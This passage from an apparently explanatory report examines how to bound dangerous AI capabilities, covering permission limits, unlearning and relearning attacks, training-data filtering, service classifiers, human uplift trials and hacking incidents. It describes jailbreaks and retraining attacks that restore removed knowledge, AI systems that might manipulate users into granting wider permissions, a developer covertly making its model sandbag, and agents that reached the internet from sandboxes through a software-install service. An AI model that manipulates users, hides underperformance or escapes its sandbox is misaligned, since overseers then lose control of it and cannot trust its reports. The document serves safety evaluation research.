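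- *Permissions* are what the system may do with those resources. They should extend no further than the task demands.

An agent that handles a company's correspondence, for example, needs access to an email account. It may need permission to read messages and write drafts, but not to send email or reset passwords.

An organisation can apply such limits without knowing exactly how capable the system is. As with any control argument, though, they work only if the system cannot get round them. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions. They also expect economic and strategic pressure to give systems wider access over time. The limits also offer no protection against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers and sets its permissions.

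Goemans and colleagues' position paper on regulation argues that testing a model before release will become less effective as more of the gains in capability come from elsewhere. They say developers should assess what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the absolute ceiling of its ability, and should test again after release as new techniques appear. They would also add oversight of the companies that build powerful systems on top of models, of the organisations that develop and deploy them, and of interactions between agents. They suggest that cloud providers might watch for unusual computing patterns, but accept that privacy law, cost and technical problems could make this impractical. They also acknowledge the objection that it would be premature to spread effort across so many measures now.

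The paper also raises a more basic objection, that the underlying model still limits what tools and computing time can achieve. Well-known demonstrations such as Big Sleep, a Google system that found a previously unknown software flaw, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people become able to do serious harm, even if the most dangerous abilities remain limited to frontier models.

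The experiments partly support the objection. Intensive hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, and MIRI found that models with more training stay ahead at every computing budget. But stronger models tend to gain more from the same additional computing, so the gap between what a model does in a limited test and what an attacker could achieve with it may widen as models improve. A capability bound is therefore most reliable for weak models and needs a much larger margin for the strong ones that might be dangerous.

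## Experiments that remove an ability from a model

A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability from a model instead of testing whether the model has it. If this worked, the developer could make an inability argument even for a model that is strong in every other respect. The developer can change the training data, the finished model's parameters (its weights), or the service through which people use the model.

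Leaving dangerous material out of the training data limits ability, because the model never learns it. Unlearning also aims to limit ability, by training a finished model further to remove knowledge, but it may only make the knowledge harder to reach. A filter on the service limits customers' access to an ability the model still has. Refusal training also changes the weights, but it mainly affects the model's willingness to use an ability.

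Retraining helps to show whether an ability is missing or only suppressed. If a little further training restores the ability, most of it was probably still in the weights, because a model that never learned the material should need much more training.

### Unlearning and relearning

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues published with an unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), the benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and its creators wanted a public alternative to existing tests, which were private and narrow. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves and cover background knowledge that someone building a weapon would need, so a high score does not show that a model could help anyone build one.

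The unlearning method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, RMU trains the model to produce fixed random activations (the numbers that each layer passes to the next) whenever the text is hazardous, and its usual activations when the text is harmless. Let z be a layer's output in the model being trained, z₀ the same layer's output in the original model, u a random direction, and c and α numbers that the researchers choose. Training then makes this sum as small as possible:

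> ‖z(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖z(harmless text) − z₀(harmless text)‖²

The later layers then receive noise when the subject is hazardous, and the model answers badly. RMU lowered WMDP scores while leaving general ability largely intact, which suggested that developers could remove dangerous knowledge without badly damaging a model's other abilities. But the training can satisfy the formula by scrambling the signal on its way through the network, without erasing the facts.

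Later tests showed that models usually still had the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review this work, including studies by Deeb and Roger and by Łucki and colleagues, and conclude that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently reversed the effects of existing methods. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that jailbreaks, rephrased questions and even training on unrelated tasks had also brought back supposedly forgotten information. Recovery through unrelated training is the clearest evidence that the model still had the knowledge, because the new training text did not contain it.

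These results changed how some researchers think capabilities should be tested. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that evaluators should alter a model's weights or activations as well as prompt it. In Le and colleagues' summary of the argument, prompting gives only a lower limit on ability, because a model may not show everything it can do, while tampering gives a more conservative estimate that can serve as an upper limit.

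A retrained model's performance is an upper limit only for some attackers. If evaluators retrain a model and it still fails, a customer who can only send prompts is unlikely to do better. But someone who has the weights might find a better attack than the evaluators did, so O'Brien and colleagues describe their own tampering tests as a lower limit on the worst case. Still, resistance to many kinds of tampering is much better evidence of inability than a low score, and they regard it as a possible basis for a safety case.

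### Leaving material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted to see whether models trained without text about dangerous biology would stay ignorant of it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using the same architecture but differently filtered training data.

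Their filter had two stages. They used a language model to extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues had collected as examples of hazardous biology. The first stage accepted any candidate training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 per cent of them. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, decided which of the remaining documents to discard. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

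The researchers also tried a stricter but cruder filter, which did not use the classifier and discarded every document with two or more key terms. It removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. A second model used the strict filter in the main stage and the classifier in the final stage, where only 5 per cent of the documents were removed. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so those with filtered data trained on some of the remaining text twice.

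Testing for ignorance turned out to be difficult. On the biology questions in WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, although guessing should score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder tests:

- *Robust multiple choice* has 868 questions. It leaves out those that three other language models could answer from the options alone, without seeing the question.
- *Verified cloze* has 1,076 questions and does not show the model the options. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer, adjusted for length, and take the most probable as its choice.

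On the cloze test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. Circuit breaking, also used in the sandbagging experiments, here scrambles a finished model's internal activity whenever the text concerns dangerous biology. Neither approach reduced general ability much. Filtering caused no visible loss on 53 academic subjects outside biology or on tests of reading and common sense, though O'Brien and colleagues warn that discarding so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

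The two approaches diverged when the researchers attacked the models by training each one on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. When the researchers trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models knew no more about dangerous biology than before. The circuit-broken models in the sandbagging experiments had been much harder to restore, perhaps because the attempts involved less training.

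The filtered models did worse than models with circuit breaking only when the researchers altered the activations directly and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. The attack failed on the cloze test, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it improved the models' test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology.

This resistance is real, but the attack used only 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the models' training text, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good training text. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Their own attack avoided this difficulty by using the documents from which they had drawn the filter's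 key terms.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another model write a question about each one that was easy to answer with the abstract and hard without it. When the filtered models could read the abstract, they did well, and about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract in this way, because it interferes with how a model processes the subject as well as with what it remembers. Combining the two methods protected better against most attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who retrained it and then supplied the abstract.

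The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, using rewritten versions of the hazardous documents. This did not help, and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false documents familiarised the models with the vocabulary, which made the answers easier to guess.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Two other groups had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain how to modify a virus, and that only a small share of documents contain them, whereas it needs no particular fact to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. If they are right, data filtering can limit an ability but can't be relied on to fix a disposition.

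The study's main weakness is that its models were not very capable to begin with. They had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers stopped training once a model scored 50 per cent on the original WMDP biology questions, barely more than it could get by always picking the longest answer. The harder tests reduce this problem, but the experiment shows that filtering can stop a weak model from learning hazardous material, and doesn't show how much a frontier model could infer from the remaining text. Several large developers said in 2025 that they filtered hazardous text, but according to O'Brien and colleagues none gave precise details of what it had removed or how it had checked the result.

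### Confining a skill to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues point out that O'Brien and colleagues' filter for dangerous documents catches 98 per cent of its targets, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are targets. More than half of what it discards is therefore useful text. The 2 per cent it misses may also matter. If a training set contained a million hazardous documents, 20,000 would get through, about as many as the retraining attack used. These 20,000 documents would be diluted among billions of harmless ones, but larger models learn more from each example.

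Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates such mistakes, called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject before training begins, and then treat each document according to its label:

- When a document is labelled dangerous, only the reserved part learns from it.
- When a document is labelled harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
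- When the label is uncertain, the whole network trains normally.

Because the reserved parameters already specialise in the subject, they also absorb most of what the model learns from dangerous documents that were not labelled as dangerous. At the end, the researchers set all the reserved parameters to zero.

The first test of selective masking was to remove Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When even a little Spanish went unlabelled, a model trained on filtered data learned the language quickly. Selective masking was less affected by the missed labels, but it made the model's English somewhat worse. The amount of Spanish that leaked into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but those models are far smaller than any in commercial use.

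They then trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. To test how thorough the removal was, they retrained the model on biology articles until it predicted them as well as a model trained on all the articles. They ran the same test on models made with RMU and with two data filters, a weak one that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

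| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak data filter | 85 million |
| Strict data filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Judged by how much retraining it takes to restore the knowledge, deleting the reserved part works as well as never training the model on the articles. The RMU model needed only a seventh as much retraining, so it had presumably kept most of the knowledge. Masking made training about 6 per cent slower, but it has a practical advantage over filtering because the developer can keep a complete copy of the model for trusted users and delete the reserved part from everyone else's copy.

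The method has to be in place when training begins, and moving knowledge that a model already has is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this in a mixture-of-experts model, a network made of many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which process each token. Its method adds new experts to a finished model, tries to shift hazardous knowledge into them, and then removes them. Selective masking alone worked poorly, because it stops the old experts from learning more about the subject but leaves their existing knowledge in place. Two further techniques, which steer hazardous text towards the new experts and promote forgetting in the old ones, reduced the knowledge left behind only from 68.4 to 64.3 per cent on the paper's measure. Removing the new experts still left between 30.5 and 36.6 points of the WMDP biology score in the rest of the network, and a separate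 clean-up had to remove them. That clean-up needs the same retraining tests as any other change to a finished model.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method for making relearning harder. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change would improve the output. Many units in a network switch off when their input is strongly negative, which leaves their gradients close to zero. The method trains the model on some hazardous text to see which units become more active, then pushes the inputs of those units far below zero so that later training has little effect on them. This should slow down an attacker who uses ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who knows about the method could presumably reset the units or add new ones. The method also depends on the attacker's text activating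 the same units as the developer's.

### General skills and dual use

All these experiments remove a model's knowledge of a particular subject. This suits harms that depend on a limited body of specialised facts, but many harmful tasks also need general abilities such as programming, planning and recovering from mistakes. The earlier attempt by Wallace and colleagues to train gpt-oss into a better hacker failed mostly because of the model's general weaknesses, such as managing time badly. Developers work hard to correct these weaknesses in every new model because they also spoil ordinary work. Few people would want to use a model whose developer had left them uncorrected to prevent hacking.

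Even within a subject, the harmful part is hard to separate from the rest. Finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Biology has more facts that could be left out without much loss, but thorough filtering soon removes useful material too. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed all of medicine. O'Brien and colleagues measured the side effects of filtering with exam questions, which do not show whether a filtered model would still be useful to a researcher developing vaccines.

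A capable model may also be able to work out what its training data left out. Anthropic reported some evidence for this when it launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It asked its models to predict how genetic changes to a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The models had no specific training for this task and could not have memorised the experimental results, which were unpublished, but they still did better than specialised protein models.

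That result also matters for restrictions on biological sequence models, which learn from genomes or proteins instead of ordinary text. Their developers can leave the sequences of dangerous viruses out of the training data. But if a general model can make similar predictions by reasoning about biology, people could still get those predictions from it. The evidence is limited, since Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and its models had presumably been trained on a great deal of biology literature. Nobody has shown that a model trained without that literature could do the same.

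Looking the information up is easier than rediscovering it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can find the missing facts, a person could have found them without the model, so the model adds little. This is a fair reply for a single fact in a single abstract. It is weaker when the work lies in finding, combining and applying results from many papers, which is where biologists who tested Mythos 5 found it most useful, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Withholding facts therefore protects best when they are hard to find and the model is too weak to work them out. (Whether scores on knowledge tests predict what a novice could do in a laboratory is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

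### Filters on the service

Anthropic left the abilities in its strongest models and restricted who could use them. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of approved organisations and Fable 5 to the public with additional classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but admitted that the classifiers blocked more than it wanted. For a time they covered most questions about biology and chemistry.

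Such a filter can work against customers. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks when nobody tried to evade the classifiers. Outsiders searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would work on nearly any request, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. But a filter does not stop someone who has the weights. The *System Card* says a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A thief would get less from a model that had never learned the material.

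One of Fable 5's restrictions, on help with building frontier language models, worked differently. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's own answers instead of switching to another model, and would not tell the user. It would weaken them by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying a small set of retrained parameters. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards.

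This measure does not fit neatly into any of the three places, because the stored weights keep the full ability, as with a filter, but the model that answers the request is less able. The revised card therefore describes the measure as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", and in effect the developer was making its own model sandbag.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected researchers' immediate reactions. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would concentrate power without slowing progress. Critics also felt that a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the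 user that it won't.

Hidden limits also make it harder to establish a capability bound. If Fable 5 did badly at designing a training run, a tester could not know whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had suppressed it. More trials would not resolve this, as with any sandbagging. The error would also be in the dangerous direction, because the model would look less capable at AI research than the copy that Anthropic's own staff could use.

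Anthropic backed down within a day or so of the launch and made the safeguard visible. Its statement, which Willison reproduces, explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand users' probing, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Requests about frontier model development now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers who connect software directly to the model receive a refusal with a reason.

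The change lets testers see when a request has been blocked, but they still have to decide how to score it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions and published two scores. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56 per cent when each block counted as a failure. Opus must therefore have correctly answered about 38 per cent of the questions, and neither score measures what Fable 5 can do. The article also describes a test of long tasks in which the software recorded the change of model only in a separate log, so testers had to search for it.

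The safeguards prevented the public from measuring Fable 5's capabilities directly. The Batch concludes that such measurement was impossible, but Anthropic could test Mythos 5 without the filters and gave some outside evaluators access to it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical programming tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent. Opus 4.8 took over in about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts.

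Now that the blocks are visible, a tester can discard them and score only the real attempts. But Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question in biology and hacking, which leaves almost nothing to score. In those fields, the public can check how well the filter works but has to rely on Anthropic and its chosen evaluators for evidence about what the model can do without it.

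## Trials that measure what people can do with a model

A test of a model alone can overestimate or underestimate what a person could do with it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen still has to do the laboratory work. Users may be unable to carry out what the model describes, or may not recognise a correct answer as correct. People can also achieve more with a model than it achieves alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomised trial with 573 consultants. Those who had ChatGPT did better than the others at three data-science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself.

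An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the model, and leave the other with the resources people would otherwise use, usually the internet. Both groups attempt a proxy task that requires as many of the skills behind the real harm as possible. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

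### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

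The tasks followed the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the core series of tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive through several generations, assemble fragments of DNA into two plasmids (small rings of DNA), and get cells to produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

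Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily arise by chance. The models seemed to help a little on single tasks. Among participants with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

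Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks (the other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA) in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, although some improvement is more likely. This estimate deserves less weight than the main comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance.

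Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". However, the trial would probably have missed a near doubling in the number of novices who finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

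Five novices in the internet group, about one in fifteen, did all the core tasks in eight weeks without any help from a language model, though they had a fully equipped laboratory. When a single success is enough to cause harm, the most able users matter more than the average one, and a trial with a few dozen people in each group provides little information about them.

### Why tests on a computer show larger gains

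The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it in advance (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median estimate was that 12 per cent of participants would finish without models and 27 per cent with them. The virologists among them expected 30 and 40 per cent.

Computer-based tests gave good reason to expect more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. (Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds.) On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, novices without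 them 5.1 per cent, and expert virologists 22.2 per cent. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from models.

The two studies used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

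Part of the explanation is that people often get less from a model than it can provide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent on a molecular biology test, while novices who could consult several models scored 25.3 per cent. In the laboratory, two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more practice with a chatbot may not be enough. A novice may also lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question.

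Another part is tacit skill, which people learn by doing a task or watching it done. Examples are keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

The tests also leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. *LABBench2* (2026) made an existing set of biology tasks more realistic, for instance by requiring models to find information in files, and accuracy fell by 26 to 46 per cent depending on the model. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) points out that test tasks invented by experts may differ from real work, where the available chemicals, instruments and earlier results restrict what a scientist can do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that routine work involves failed experiments and ambiguous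 images, which tests built from published figures may miss.

Uplift also depends on what the control group has. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a virus design problem, all participants received the paper that described the method. Those without models then did about as well as those with them (58.2 against 53.4 per cent).

### Wrong advice and the models of 2026

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give evidence against concluding from the laboratory trial that a lack of hands-on skill is what stops novices and that better models would make little difference. They are part of a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that reread participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

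The team focused on the plasmid task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments before doing any laboratory work. Choosing them only requires comparing sequences, so a good model should be able to do it. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make both plasmids, which suggested that most of the others had failed during the laboratory work.

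But many had requested several fragments, only some of them correct. According to their notebooks, 27 used the wrong fragments in their last attempt and another four used the wrong assembly method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have made the plasmids. The true number would probably be lower, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the rest of the work.

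Rodriguez and colleagues report that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions much worse. Some of the apparent limit on people therefore came from the models, and newer models have partly removed it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for models with better tools and interfaces.

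The trial therefore cannot provide a capability bound for 2026 models, and no published trial has repeated it with them. Once they knew the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7 per cent of people with models to finish in a 2026 repeat. The notebook evidence gives reason to expect a higher figure, but nobody knows by how much, because people who get past the plasmid task still have to produce the virus.

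### Persuasion, where the test is close to the harm

Tests come much closer to reality when the model can produce the result directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change someone's mind in a written conversation. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British political policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

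The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which reduced its lead to 4.1 points. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average effect.

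In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

These experiments measure a small version of the real outcome. A campaign that wanted to influence voters by text message would need the model to do almost exactly what it did in the experiment, and would need no laboratory skill or special materials. A safety argument can therefore no longer rest on the claim that these models cannot out-persuade experts in a written conversation.

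A large-scale influence campaign would still face obstacles that the experiments removed. The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the political experiments, while a campaign would have to reach people who hadn't agreed to one. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller decision than choosing how to vote.

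The experiments also show that a model's persuasiveness depends partly on the conditions under which it is used. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come mainly from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation, whether or not they are true. A developer could in principle impose the same limit on a service without changing the model.

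### Limits set by people and materials

In biology, a model can score better than experts while making the people who use it hardly more dangerous. This depends on the users, their equipment and their suppliers as well as the model, so it can change while the model's parameters stay the same. People may learn to ask better questions, or someone else may build a tool that writes the questions for them. A biologist may also need much less help than the novices in a trial did.

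Robots could take over some of the work that novices do badly. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes how the two companies connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The model designed experiments on mixtures that make proteins without living cells, the robots carried them out, and the model used the results to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making a test protein was 40 per cent below the previous record. People prepared and loaded the materials, but the model did not depend on their skill at the bench. In Active Site's trial, some participants could use GPT-5 during the last two weeks, but they had to do everything by hand.

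This was an easier problem than making a virus. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, explains that people loaded the machines, chose the problem and set the constraints, and that the largest improvement came in a round when they had also supplied better DNA and cell extract. Robots that can handle varied laboratory work are further off. *LabVLA* (2026), a study of AI-controlled laboratory robots, reports a substantial gap between succeeding in simulation and being reliable enough for real experiments, where equipment drifts and samples become contaminated. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a survey of the field by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI widely but that it helps less in the laboratory.

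Getting materials is a separate obstacle, which Active Site's trial did not measure because it supplied a working laboratory and everything the tasks required. Governments can make materials harder to get. A *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire in November 2026 reports that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism. If such rules work, they reduce what a person can do with any model, including one whose developer has no safeguards.

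Success in a trial is also only one step towards a disaster. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a new trial found 25 per cent of novices succeeding with models and 5 per cent without them. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the estimated risk. This may be partly because the estimate included laboratory accidents, most of which would not involve novices.

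A developer who argues that a model is safe because novices cannot use it to make a weapon has to track changes in laboratory automation and the supply of materials as well as changes in its own models.

### What a trial costs

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author's account for METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The paper appeared six months after the last session, and the reanalysis of the notebooks almost nine months after that.

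A written exercise is much faster than a laboratory trial. Reflection, an AI developer, gave novices five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes, despite a small sample and one extreme result, that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison cannot establish this, because no participant worked without a model. At most, the scores could show that the plans were poor. The report acknowledges that the exercise did not test laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work, and says Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials.

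METR's author does not expect developers to run a full trial for every model, and instead proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps every six months, to check whether the quicker tests used for each release still predict what people can do. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model costs little. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to arrange, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

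Such a schedule works only if the developer can still strengthen a model's safeguards when a later trial finds more uplift than expected, so it does not suit open-weight models.

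## What incidents show about ability and access

Researchers running a trial decide what the model and its users have to work with, but in an incident nobody has adjusted the target to suit an experiment, and the model's access may differ from what its developer intended. In several cases between 2025 and July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations, mostly during tests of the agents' hacking skills. For each case, we can compare what tests had shown the model could do, its intended access, its actual access, and what it did.

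### A simulated attack on an undefended network

The clearest forecast came from The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation, in which a model has to explore a company's network and finally take it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

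Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. The two versions also differed on AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. The April version never completed it, and the May version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned that the April failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. A claim that "Mythos Preview" could not complete Cooling Tower would have been out of date within about a month, even though the product's name had not changed.

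AISI gave Mythos Preview access to a simulated network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones. The simulation also did not test whether a model would obtain access by itself or attack without instructions.

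### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible for what followed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. They ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. They could install software through a service inside OpenAI's network, and that service had its own internet connection.

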